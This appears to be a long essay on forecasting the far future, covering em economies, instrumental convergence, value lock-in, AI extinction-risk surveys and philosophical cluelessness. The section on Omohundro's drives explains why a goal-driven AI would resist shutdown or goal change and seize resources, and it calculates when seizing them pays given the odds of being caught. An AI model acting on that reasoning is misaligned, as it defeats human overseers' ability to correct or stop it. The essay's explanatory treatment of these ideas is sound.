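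Hanson replied that most of his predictions would survive Caplan's criticism, and challenged him to check five random pages. *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, begins with a page on why an em economy should grow faster than ours, partly because it would replace inefficient arrangements more aggressively. This growth prediction depends on competition and hardly at all on the ems' personalities, whereas a prediction about their religion depends almost entirely on their personalities.

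The scenario also needs brain emulation to arrive before other kinds of AI transform the economy. In *Book review* (2016), Bayesian Investor thought the book's most uncertain assumptions were those related to human-level intelligence being hard to understand, and noted that Hanson doesn't tackle later eras in which stranger minds may dominate. Nobody has emulated a human brain yet, but developers have trained very capable AI systems, so the scenario looks less likely than it did in 2016. The argument about wages applies to any machine that can do the work and is cheap to copy.

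Hanson also cites old forecasts as proof that basic theory can reveal important features of the distant future. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Book Review* replies that most of them covered only the next 10 to 30 years and were simple numerical estimates rather than descriptions of a whole society.

### Means that suit many ends

Even if a superintelligence had no rivals to compete with, we might still predict some of what it would do. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* that systems that repeatedly improve themselves would develop four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

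A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips illustrates the reasoning. Destroying it or changing its goal would probably mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire metal and energy, because it can use them to make more paperclips. A machine whose goal is to cure diseases would have much the same reasons, which is why people call these instrumental goals. Bostrom refined the idea in 2012 as the "instrumental convergence" thesis.

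In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro defined such drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", not as inevitable. Some goals also work against them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible, and one that wants to be as unintelligent as possible. A machine whose only aim is to sort today's post by midnight would have little reason to acquire resources beyond what that task needs.

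A means can also be useful without being worth the risk. Suppose a machine has a 95% chance of completing its task with the resources it has, and a 97% chance if it seizes more. If there is a 5% chance that people will catch it and shut it down, its chance of success after trying is

0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 92%

so it does better by leaving the resources alone. If the risk of shutdown is only 1%, its chance rises to about 96% and seizing them pays. The prediction is therefore more reliable for machines that people can't stop.

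The claim that *most* goals lead to these drives has the same weakness as antipredictions about alien bodies, since nobody will pick a machine's goals at random from all imaginable ones. The thesis is easier to defend as a conditional claim. If a very capable agent has a large, long-lasting goal, we should expect it to protect itself and gather resources. We still won't know whether it will get those resources by trade, persuasion or theft, or what it will use them for.

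### Bostrom's tracks

In 1998, Bostrom suggested that a forecaster could list the values a superintelligence is likely to have. This was part of his "track hypothesis", which holds that the future contains several possible tracks, one for each plausible value, and that once events are on a track, they lead inexorably to a world that contains as much of that value as possible. He expected a superintelligence to expand in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, gradually arranging the matter it reached into whatever served the value best.

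Physics and instrumental goals both suggest the expansion, but the tracks depend on further assumptions. A single value has to prevail, and the superintelligence must never abandon it. The value must also be something one can always have more of, such as pleasure. Following a rule like "keep your promises" or "leave people alone" doesn't require rearranging a galaxy. And if several groups with different values share power, they may settle on a compromise that maximizes none of those values.

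The hypothesis could therefore be right that early values matter enormously but wrong about what they lead to. Bostrom also pointed out that we might know which value would prevail and still have no idea what life would be like. For example, we could know that the universe will contain as much pleasure as possible but be unable to imagine how that pleasure would feel.

### A world that stops changing

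The world stays on one course only if something keeps it there, and so far nothing has kept human societies the same for very long. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that they may eventually settle into a lasting state, as a roulette ball moves wildly while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot.

Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions can resist change for a very long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence would make lock-in technically feasible for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

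An institution first needs an accurate record of its values. Writing preserves only part of what people think, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new moral problem. A computer could preserve a whole mind that understood the values and could answer questions about them. Copies protect the record from damage. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of corruption and the institution goes by the majority, the chance of error is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and 1 in 2 billion with eleven. These odds require the copies to fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart.

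A dominant power also needs AI systems that keep enforcing its rules. MacAskill imagines one that gives an AI the goal of enforcing a constitution and puts it in charge of every military and police robot. As these machines learn, their goals might drift, so the dominant power regularly reloads the original AI to check that they still follow the constitution as it was first meant.

Death would no longer bring in new leaders. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Citizens might not rebel if the regime could design them to approve of it. New inventions would stop disrupting the political order once there was little left to discover. Foreign enemies wouldn't threaten the regime if it were the only world power, or if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack.

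It is unclear how much difference death makes. Finnveden and his co-authors report that Caplan considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged.

Leaders wouldn't need all this technology at the start. A government that could secure itself for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power shrinks from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which take about 10,000 years, and it will eventually lose power. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the government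 has about an 81% chance of never losing power.

Finnveden and his co-authors add that if society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand.

The authors claim only that lock-in is feasible, not that it will happen. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI a chosen goal reliably, and they concede that they can't rule out every source of drift. If an institution let its AIs think freely about ethics, the AIs might all reach the same conclusions, whatever values they began with. An alien civilisation could also be stronger than the locked-in society. Leaving aliens aside, the authors still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

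If they are right, forecasts don't have to get steadily worse the further ahead they go. Someone living just after lock-in could predict the main values of the next million years better than anyone has ever predicted those of the next century. For us, nearly all the uncertainty is about which values get locked in, so a forecast of values in the year 1,000,000 might be about as good as one for the year 3000.

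That doesn't make either forecast good. MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, which would reduce the standard deviation by only about 18%. The decisions that determine the outcome might also be hurried. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in under a decade, and illustrates the problem with a Cuban Missile Crisis compressed into 31 hours. Choices made that quickly could easily depend on accidents that nobody can foresee.

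### How much is left to forecast

Leitl's objection that there might be no banking or art after the Singularity applies to much of this. We can't use wages to predict anything about a world without employers. In a message that Hanson quoted, Leitl wasn't sure that even Darwin's theory would still apply to superintelligences. Yudkowsky went further at the symposium and asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources, or more than one agent. A single agent would have nobody to trade with or compete against.

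These are good reasons not to rely on any single regularity, but they don't rule out all of them. Selection is strongest when nobody controls the competition and lock-in is most likely when somebody does, so a forecaster can estimate how likely each case is and use the regularity that fits it. Scarcity would also be harder to eliminate than institutions such as banks, because the speed of light limits how much matter and energy anyone can reach by a given date.

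The objection about how little we can predict is harder to answer. Both the Eudaimonians and the Locusts expand, so we can't infer from a civilisation's spread through space that anybody in it is happy, or even conscious. Assadi mentions Bostrom's idea that digital minds might lose the ability to have experiences because experience doesn't help them compete.

The confidence levels below are rough judgements, and most hold only if the assumption beside them does.

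| Claim | Main assumption | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will signal faster than light | Relativity is right about this | Very high |
| The fastest settlers will dominate the frontier | Many generations and no control over settlement | High if so |
| Copied workers will earn about what they cost to run | Anyone can copy them, and they compete for work | High if so |
| Very capable agents will protect themselves and gather resources | They have large, lasting goals and nobody can stop them | Fairly high if so |
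| The world will end up maximizing one value | One value prevails, never changes and has no upper limit | Low that all of this holds |
| Some values or institutions will last for millions of years | AI can keep a fixed goal, and a dominant power wants it to | Moderate that this is possible, lower that it will happen |

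## If the direction is unknown, do hopes and fears cancel out?

A forecaster could be sure that superintelligences will gather resources and spread to other stars, and still have no idea whether this would be good or bad for people. She might conclude that the good and bad possibilities balance, so that the Singularity is neither worth fearing nor worth hoping for. In practice, people who start from this ignorance usually go on to conclude either that we will probably be fine or that we will probably die.

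### "We should take the plunge"

The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known case for going ahead with AI in his Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (March 2023). He argued that most living Americans had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", without radical technological change, and that AI was about to end this. He compared AI to the printing press, which nobody had any real idea how people would use when it was new. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen thinks anyone who could rerun history would still choose to have the press.

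He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" towards predictions that AI will destroy humanity. In his view, every specific scenario is pretty unlikely, and extinction is one distant possibility among many. He thinks intelligent people who discuss the future from a blank slate talk themselves into expecting disaster because destruction is easy to describe, while explaining how a transformed society would work takes a lot of detail.

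Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answered that we face radical uncertainty with or without AI, since the old stability is ending anyway, partly because American dominance is under strain. In his view, AI at least brings benefits such as cheap intelligence and help with other dangers. He still wants people to work on making AI safe, and has helped fund some of that work.

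Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He wasn't sure what the best version of Cowen's argument was, so he tried three.

Perhaps Cowen meant that things rarely kill humanity, so we need strong evidence before we expect AI to do it. In response, Alexander imagines astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. We have never been in that situation, so we have no past rate to use, and people can just as easily invent opposite ones. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a rate of 0%. By Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human ancestor about a dozen times, and the earlier one disappeared each time,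 which suggests 100%.

Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction has a 1% chance if it is one of a hundred possible outcomes. By that reasoning, thinking of more reasons for the starship's visit would lower the chance that it is dangerous. Alexander also considered the view that a danger has a probability of zero until somebody proves it. He compared this with doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

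These criticisms seriously weaken the argument that extinction is unlikely because every specific scenario is unlikely. In the year 100, any detailed prediction of how the Roman Empire would end was very unlikely to be right, but people could safely predict that it would end somehow. Extinction could likewise happen in many ways. The printing press is also a weaker precedent than it looks. Nobody in 1950 could have predicted the whole history of nuclear power, but an engineer could still tell that a particular reactor design was liable to explode.

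Cowen's answer about the plane is better than Alexander allows, since uncertainty alone is no reason to reject one of two very uncertain options. But it is no reason to choose one either, and Cowen chooses AI because he expects its benefits to outweigh its harms considerably, expects little benefit from holding back, and sees no prospect of international cooperation. These are all forecasts about the medium-term effects of a radical technology, and he says nobody is good at making such forecasts. The two options may also not be equally uncertain, since people have long experience of surviving wars and plagues but none of living with superintelligence.

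Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, and says he reached that number by thinking about the question for a long time. He says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a 50% chance, and that you need a specific argument to give it any other number. That rule fails here, as it did for Keynes's unseen book cover, because it would give 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone immortal" and "AI will change very little", when at most one of them can be true.

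### Survival as a narrow target

Some people who fear AI draw the opposite conclusion from ignorance. Humans need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures. Hardly any of the ways a superintelligence could arrange the matter on Earth would meet those needs, so they argue that if we don't know which arrangement it will choose, we should expect to die. A similar argument is that very few of the goals it could have include keeping people alive.

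This is Cowen's list of scenarios again with different entries. What either side concludes depends on what it decides to count:

| What gets equal weight | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| A hundred scenarios, one of them extinction | 1% |
| Extinction or survival | 50% |
| Every arrangement of the matter on Earth | Almost 100% |
| Every number of people alive, from zero to many trillions | Almost 0% |

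The last row would reassure anyone who trusted the row above it, and no fact about AI supports one row over the other. This is the problem with the principle of indifference, except that here people seem to choose the list that supports what they already believe.

But developers don't pick a machine's goals at random, so they can have a good chance of giving it safe goals even if few possible goals are safe. Suppose they have a 90% chance of giving a superintelligence the goals they intend, those goals would keep people alive, and any mistake would cause human extinction. The chance of extinction is then 10%, whether one in a thousand possible goals is safe or one in a trillion.

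The argument for fear therefore requires a reason to think that developers aim badly, and people have offered some good ones. Aircraft engineers could learn from prototypes that crashed, but developers might not get the chance to learn from their first serious mistake with a superintelligence. They also have to infer a system's goals from its behaviour, and a machine with almost any large goal would have instrumental reasons to resist correction. Someone persuaded by these points may reasonably expect disaster, but her expectation rests on her beliefs about machines and their developers, and the vast number of fatal arrangements adds no support to it.

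Hope can rest on evidence too. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that people often pursue good things for their own sake but seldom pursue bad things that way, so the best possible futures are more likely than the worst. This difference in human motives keeps hopes and fears from simply cancelling out. The argument is less reassuring about harm caused as a side effect, such as the suffering of hens kept in tiny cages. It would also be much weaker if people redesigned their own minds, or if minds with quite different motives took over.

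### What researchers expect

People who study AI don't behave as if hopes and fears cancel out. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers since 2016, most recently in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the researchers answered in December 2024 and that AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%.

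In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Both times, the mean was much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. In the latest survey, about a quarter of researchers gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that another quarter gave 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

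AI Impacts also asks researchers to divide their probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

When asked in 2024 which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety, including many who disagreed about pace.

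None of these figures measures the risk itself. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Answers also depend heavily on wording. The researchers' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but for the automation of every occupation it was 2098. Answers also depend on who responds. The organisers of a public event at Harvard on the dangers of AI put a slightly altered version of the extinction question to their audience, who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and the median answer fell between 40% and 60%.

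The 2022 tournament on risks to humanity tried to do better by having participants argue with each other. After the discussion, superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). AI specialists' estimate was still about eight times as high, at about 3%, the figure quoted in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

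The superforecasters' predictions of AI's test results had also been less accurate. That is a reason to trust their 0.38% estimate only slightly less, because someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that she is sceptical of such forecasts, and wrote in a recent book that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". But she also wrote that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. If she has grounds for that judgement, we aren't wholly clueless.

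AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that these numbers don't come from any tested model or method, and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The objection doesn't claim that the risk is low, so it doesn't commit the safe uncertainty fallacy. It proposes a default for governments, which people can defend on political grounds without any probabilities. But the same principle also applies to developers who build something that might kill their neighbours, since they impose on other people their own controversial belief that it won't.

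Hopes and fears cancel out only if the possible gains and losses match after each is multiplied by its probability, which would be a strange coincidence even if the probabilities were equal. Suppose someone gives 10% to an extremely good future and 10% to extinction. If she thinks extinction would be five times as bad as the good future would be good, her fears outweigh her hopes five to one. If she thinks a flourishing galaxy is worth far more than everything on Earth today, her hopes may outweigh her fears.

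### The bandit who spared Hitler's ancestor

If nobody could tell which actions make the future better, there might still be nothing to do about it. The philosopher James Lenman raised this problem for ordinary actions as well as grand ones in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences.

Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC. The bandit kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Judged by its total consequences, sparing her may have been worse than the killings.

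Most of us are in the bandit's position, because very small events affect who is born. If a couple conceive a child a minute later than they would have, a different sperm probably reaches the egg and a different person results. That person meets and delays other people, and has children, and after enough generations almost everyone alive is someone who would not otherwise have existed. So we can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences of what we do. Lenman concluded that we have no idea which acts have the best consequences, so we should be guided by something else.

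The usual reply is that we should judge an act by its *expected* consequences, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Sparing the woman might lead to a Hitler, but it might equally lead to someone who prevents one. If these possibilities cancel out, only the foreseeable good of saving her life remains.

Lenman gave two answers to this. The first is that the reply relies on the principle of indifference, which he distrusts. The second is that even if the unforeseeable effects do cancel, the remaining reason is very feeble. He compares it to choosing between two plans for the D-Day landings when the only known difference is that a dog will break its leg under one of them. The second answer is less convincing. If the planner knows of no other difference, the dog's leg is a good enough reason to choose the other plan. It seems feeble because plans for a real invasion would differ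 in many other ways, and the planner should be looking for those differences.

### Holding a door and buying a bed net

The philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks the reply is right in some cases and wrong in others. In *Cluelessness* (2016), she distinguishes between what she calls simple and complex cluelessness.

Simple cluelessness is what we face when we hold a door open for a stranger. Suppose this does him one unit of good and delays him by five seconds, and that years later the delay means one child is born instead of another. Say the new child has a one in a hundred million chance of becoming a tyrant who does ten billion units of harm. The expected harm is then 100 units, which is a hundred times the benefit of holding the door. But the child who would otherwise have been born had the same chance of becoming a tyrant, so the whole sum is

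1 − 100 + 100 = 1

The two histories could differ enormously, but we have no reason to expect the difference to favour either act. For every story in which holding the door leads to a tyrant, there is an equally well supported story in which letting it close does. Greaves thinks a limited form of the principle of indifference is safe here. It avoids the cube factory problem because it only requires us to notice that swapping the two acts makes no difference to the evidence, not to divide up all the possible futures.

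This symmetry depends on a good deal of knowledge. We know roughly how conception works, and that holding a door for five seconds doesn't make the birth of a better child any more or less likely than the birth of a worse one. Someone who thought that kind acts caused tyrants to be born could not treat the good and bad possibilities as cancelling out.

Greaves's example of complex cluelessness is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. The nets predictably save children's lives. They also affect the size of the population, but it isn't obvious whether they increase it, because parents who expect their children to live often have fewer. A larger population may produce more ideas, or it may put more strain on land and governments. These effects could last much longer than the lives of the children saved. There are reasons to expect good effects and reasons to expect bad ones, but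 they differ in kind, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

To see why this is worse than simple cluelessness, count the lives saved as one unit of good. Suppose the long-run effects come to either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, and let *w* be the probability that they are good. The expected total is

1 + 100*w* − 100(1 − *w*) = 200*w* − 99

If *w* is exactly 50%, the total is 1 and only the lives saved matter, as with the door. But we can't infer from demography that *w* is exactly 50%. Someone might find any value from 40% to 60% defensible, which gives totals from −19 to +21.

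A small improvement affects the two cases differently. If holding the door did two units of good instead of one, the reason to do it would be twice as strong. If the bed nets saved twice as many lives for the same money, with the same long-run effects, the range would shift only to between −18 and +22, and we would be about as unsure as before.

Many sensible donors choose to count only the lives saved. That may well be the right decision about what to care about or how far ahead to look, but it doesn't show that the long-run effects are zero.

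### Do the effects wash out?

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives three arguments that nobody can justifiably believe that anything we do now will have more than a negligible good influence a billion years from now.

One concerns infinity. If there is any chance that our acts have infinitely many good and bad effects, then the expected total includes an infinite gain minus an infinite loss, which has no definite value, and adding a finite benefit doesn't give it one. This is a problem for the arithmetic over any period, not just a billion years. It would also prevent us from comparing two ways to spend this afternoon, unless we gave less weight to very distant effects or ignored them. Schwitzgebel takes it as a reason to do something of that kind.

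Another is a form of cluelessness. Schwitzgebel thinks we can't justifiably say that even a nuclear war would be more likely to have bad effects than good ones after a billion years. A war might teach its survivors to avoid the worse weapons of later centuries, or it might leave them poorer, more warlike and less able to cope with the next danger. It is hard to say that these possibilities balance exactly, and just as hard to say how much one outweighs the other. The deaths a nuclear war would cause are still a reason to prevent it.

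His remaining argument is about compounding. Even if an act starts by pushing the world in a good direction, many later events could undo the push. Suppose an effect has a 99% chance of surviving each million years. Its chance of lasting a billion years is

0.99^1000 ≈ 1 in 23,000

If the chance is 90% instead, the result is about 1 in 10⁴⁶.

The economist's usual question is whether a large enough prize makes up for such odds, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney worked this out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). He considers spending money to make it slightly more likely that an intelligent civilisation survives. Each year there is a constant chance *r* that some later event makes the effort irrelevant, for example because a different catastrophe destroys the civilisation that the money saved. The probability that the effect still exists after *t* years is then about *e*^(−*rt*).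 If the money raises the chance of survival by *p*, and survival is worth *v* each year, the expected value is

*p* × *v* × ∫₀^∞ *e*^(−*rt*) d*t* = *pv* / *r*

So dividing by *r* replaces an endless future with one that lasts 1/*r* years on average. For an illustration with invented numbers, let *p* be one in a billion and *v* be ten billion years of human life every year. Then *pv* is 10, and the result depends on *r* as follows:

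| Yearly chance that the effect ends | Average duration (years) | Expected gain (years of life) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 10 million |

If the same money could buy medicines that would certainly give people 3,000 more years of life, the medicines would be the better choice in the top row and the worse choice in the others.

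The future can be worth even more if civilisation spreads through space. The volume it has reached then grows roughly as the cube of time, and its value may grow at the same rate. If it does, the formula's denominator has *r*⁴ in place of *r*, so halving *r* would multiply the expected gain by sixteen.

We don't know *r*, and this uncertainty favours the distant future. Suppose someone is 99% sure that *r* is 1 in 100 and gives a 1% chance to 1 in a million. The average duration is

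0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,100 years

which makes the expected gain about 101,000 years of life, far more than the medicines offer. But 99% of it comes from a possibility that she considers very unlikely. Tarsney's own conclusion has the same two sides. The case for focusing on the far future looks robust to someone who simply maximizes expected value, but on some reasonable views about the world it depends on minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs. Many people don't want to base their decisions on those.

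The constant rate is a simplification. If some values become locked in after the Singularity, the chance that an effect disappears could fall towards zero, and compounding would no longer eliminate the effect. If superhuman minds instead keep transforming the world faster and faster, that chance could rise. Schwitzgebel's negligible odds and Tarsney's enormous payoffs both depend on which of these happens.

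Tarsney's model also doesn't resolve cluelessness, because it shows that persistence makes an effect more important but not whether the effect is good. In the model, effects fade but never turn from good to bad, and *p* is positive because Tarsney assumes the money helps. If the money actually made survival less likely, the same formula would give a loss of the same size.

### Considerations nobody has thought of

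Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who writes about altruism and decision-making, thinks we rarely know the sign. In a 2025 series that begins with *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, he addresses people who want to do what is best for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To compare two acts impartially, we have to weigh all their consequences, including the distant ones.
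2. We are unaware of many important possibilities. We haven't merely failed to estimate them, we have never thought of them, and we understand others only vaguely.
3. Any single number for the net effect of these possibilities would be arbitrary, so an honest estimate is a range.
4. For acts meant to affect the far future, the range is so wide that it includes both good and bad totals.
5. So we have no impartial grounds for calling such an act better or worse than its alternative.

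The history of AI has an example of what he is worried about. Someone who warned about superintelligence in 2000 might have listed several ways the warning could help and a few ways it could backfire, such as making the subject look silly. She probably wouldn't have thought of a wealthy reader taking the warning seriously enough to found a company to build superintelligence first. Yet concern about the dangers of AI was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI in 2015.

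DiGiovanni argues that we aren't entitled to assume that considerations nobody has thought of cancel out just because they could point either way. The comparison with the door supports him. We know why delaying a stranger has no tendency to produce tyrants, but we know nothing similar about the unforeseen effects of warning people about a technology. One such effect seems to have occurred because influential people listened, which was also what made the warning effective.

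A better reply treats the considerations we know about as a sample. Suppose seven of the ten that somebody has found favour an act. If they were a random sample of equally important considerations, the rule that gave 11/12 for another head after ten heads would give

(7 + 1) / (10 + 2) ≈ 67%

for the next one to favour it too. Unfortunately, people find considerations by looking for them, and those who already like a plan find more reasons for it. The ten will also differ in importance, and one new consideration could outweigh them all. So the sample gives us some evidence about what we have missed, and how much it gives depends on who did the searching.

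Others might object that people constantly act without knowing everything that could happen, often with good results. The doctors who eradicated smallpox in the 1970s couldn't have listed all the effects eradication would have over the next fifty years. DiGiovanni can answer that we call their work a success because of the people it saved, and that nobody has been able to check its effects on the next million years. The record is good evidence that well-designed efforts achieve goals people can observe, but weak evidence about their effects further in the future.

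The argument concerns the total of all effects for all time. It may also seem absurd to have no idea whether deflecting an asteroid that would kill everyone makes that total better, but we would still have the ordinary reason to deflect it, which is that eight billion people would rather live. DiGiovanni allows that people can have other kinds of reasons for acting, even where impartial reasoning gives no answer. He disputes the further claim that the far future makes the case for deflection a trillion times stronger.

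The argument is weakest at step 4. A wide range doesn't have to include zero, and whether it does has to be judged separately for each act. Consider a law that makes AI companies report serious accidents. It could have bad effects that nobody has imagined, but its main effect is to help people notice their mistakes, including mistakes about the law itself. Someone might reasonably expect that to help in many different futures. Better information would also help whoever wants to misuse AI, and that has to be weighed too, but it doesn't show that the benefits and harms must cancel out or that they can't be compared.

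### When things really do balance

A forecaster can use Greaves's comparison of the two acts as a test by swapping the options and asking whether her evidence would support the new version as well as it did the old one. It would in the case of the stranger at the door. It would also if she had to choose between two sealed envelopes that a machine had shuffled, since she knows how the machine shuffles. In such cases she can justifiably let the unknown effects cancel and decide based on the effects she can foresee.

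The reasons for pausing AI development differ from the reasons for speeding it up, so there is no guarantee that they cancel out. A pause gives people more time to study the machines, but it may also hand the lead to developers who ignore it. Acceleration brings cures sooner but leaves less time to correct mistakes. Anyone who says these considerations have equal weight is making an estimate and needs to defend it.

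Not knowing whether humanity will flourish or die out doesn't make the two equally likely. Billions of people are trying to bring about the first and almost nobody the second, which favours hope. But flourishing needs many things to go right for a very long time, while extinction has to happen only once. A forecaster who can't say how much weight these considerations deserve may have to give a range of probabilities, because an estimate of 50% would imply that they balance, and none of her evidence supports that.

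## How should a forecaster treat what cannot be foreseen?

A range of probabilities is one of several ways to handle ignorance. To compare them, suppose somebody asks a forecaster in 2026 whether the world economy will grow by more than 10% in 2045. (From 2000 to 2019 it grew by a little under 4% a year.) She divides the possibilities into four cases. Her figures are made up for illustration.

| Future | What happens | Weight | Chance of growth above 10% |
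|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | People still do most of the work | 50% | 0% |
| Rapid growth | Machines do most of the work | 20% | 80% |
| Collapse | War, disease or another disaster shrinks the economy | 10% | 0% |
| Catch-all | Something she hasn't thought of | 20% | ? |

The zeros simplify the arithmetic. In a real forecast she would use small probabilities instead, because the log score sets no limit on the penalty for a zero that turns out wrong. The first three rows give a chance of 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. The catch-all adds between 0 and 20 percentage points, so her answer lies between 16% and 36%.

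### How big should the catch-all be?

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be, because she would have to grasp a set of possibilities that she mostly can't describe. But she can keep one for whatever she suspects she has left out. (De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects the common argument that standard probability theory can't handle new possibilities because it would need defective catch-alls.)

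Past surprises can help a forecaster judge how much to allow for the unforeseen. Steele and Stefánsson say we should be open to unknown possibilities in new or complicated situations, especially if similar ones have surprised us before. In the late 1960s, when scientists first sent messages between computers the size of small houses, most people couldn't foresee carrying a computer in their pocket.

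Our forecaster might look up twelve old forecasts of economic growth twenty years ahead, and find that in two of them the most important development was missing from the list. The rule that predicted another head after a run of heads then gives

(2 + 1) / (12 + 2) ≈ 21%

for a miss this time, which is roughly her 20%. She has to be strict about what counts as a miss, because a list that includes "things change a lot" can never fail. And none of the twelve forecasts had to deal with machines smarter than people, so 20% may be too low.

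The forecaster can also form a view about what the catch-all contains. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a policy-maker deciding whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. She prefers spraying in every case she can describe. She may still refuse, because the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have often been bad, which makes her pessimistic about the cases she can't describe. Similarly, a forecaster who argued that growth above 10% is so unusual that most surprises won't produce it could put the missing figure in the table below 50%. Her answer would then be at most 26%.

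Suppose she later realises that machines might keep running a growing economy after people have died out. She could move five points from the catch-all to this new possibility and leave the other three at 50, 20 and 10. That would follow reverse Bayesianism, the rule that discovering a new possibility shouldn't change the relative odds of the old ones.

Steele and Stefánsson show that the rule sometimes fails. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they are planning your surprise party. This possibility, which you hadn't considered, makes an affair less likely relative to ordinary friendship. Similarly, if our forecaster had never considered that governments might limit how much work machines can do, learning of this possibility should make her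 think continuation is more likely relative to rapid growth. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that there is a general rule for revising beliefs after such a discovery.

They do defend a rule about what to expect beforehand. Suppose you give sunshine 40%, cloud 40%, and some weather you can't think of 20%. Learning that the missing weather is mist may make you more or less confident that it will be neither sunny nor cloudy. But you shouldn't expect to become more confident on average, because then you should raise the 20% now. They make an exception when you don't trust your later judgement, for instance because you will have taken a mind-altering drug.

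### Expecting to change your mind

The same rule applies to ordinary evidence. The forecaster's 10% for collapse should equal the average of the figures she might hold later, each weighted by how likely she is to hold it. Suppose she thinks there is a 15% chance that by 2035 some event, such as a war between great powers, will have raised it to 50%. In the other 85% of cases it must fall to an average of *x*, where

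0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × *x* = 10%

so *x* is about 3%. She is more than five times as likely to become less worried as to become more worried, and yet the expected change is zero. A balance in expectation therefore doesn't mean equal odds of moving up and down.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that a forecaster should therefore never think it more than 50% likely that her probability for something will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. For example, if she gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance, she should be at least 90% sure that she will never give it 10%.

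Carlsmith noticed people breaking this rule. They weren't worried about AI until a company released a better system, and then they became much more worried, though they could have predicted that better systems would come. He had done it himself. He thinks this happens partly because dangers feel more real up close, as they do to young men who go to war knowing that friends may die and then watch it happen.

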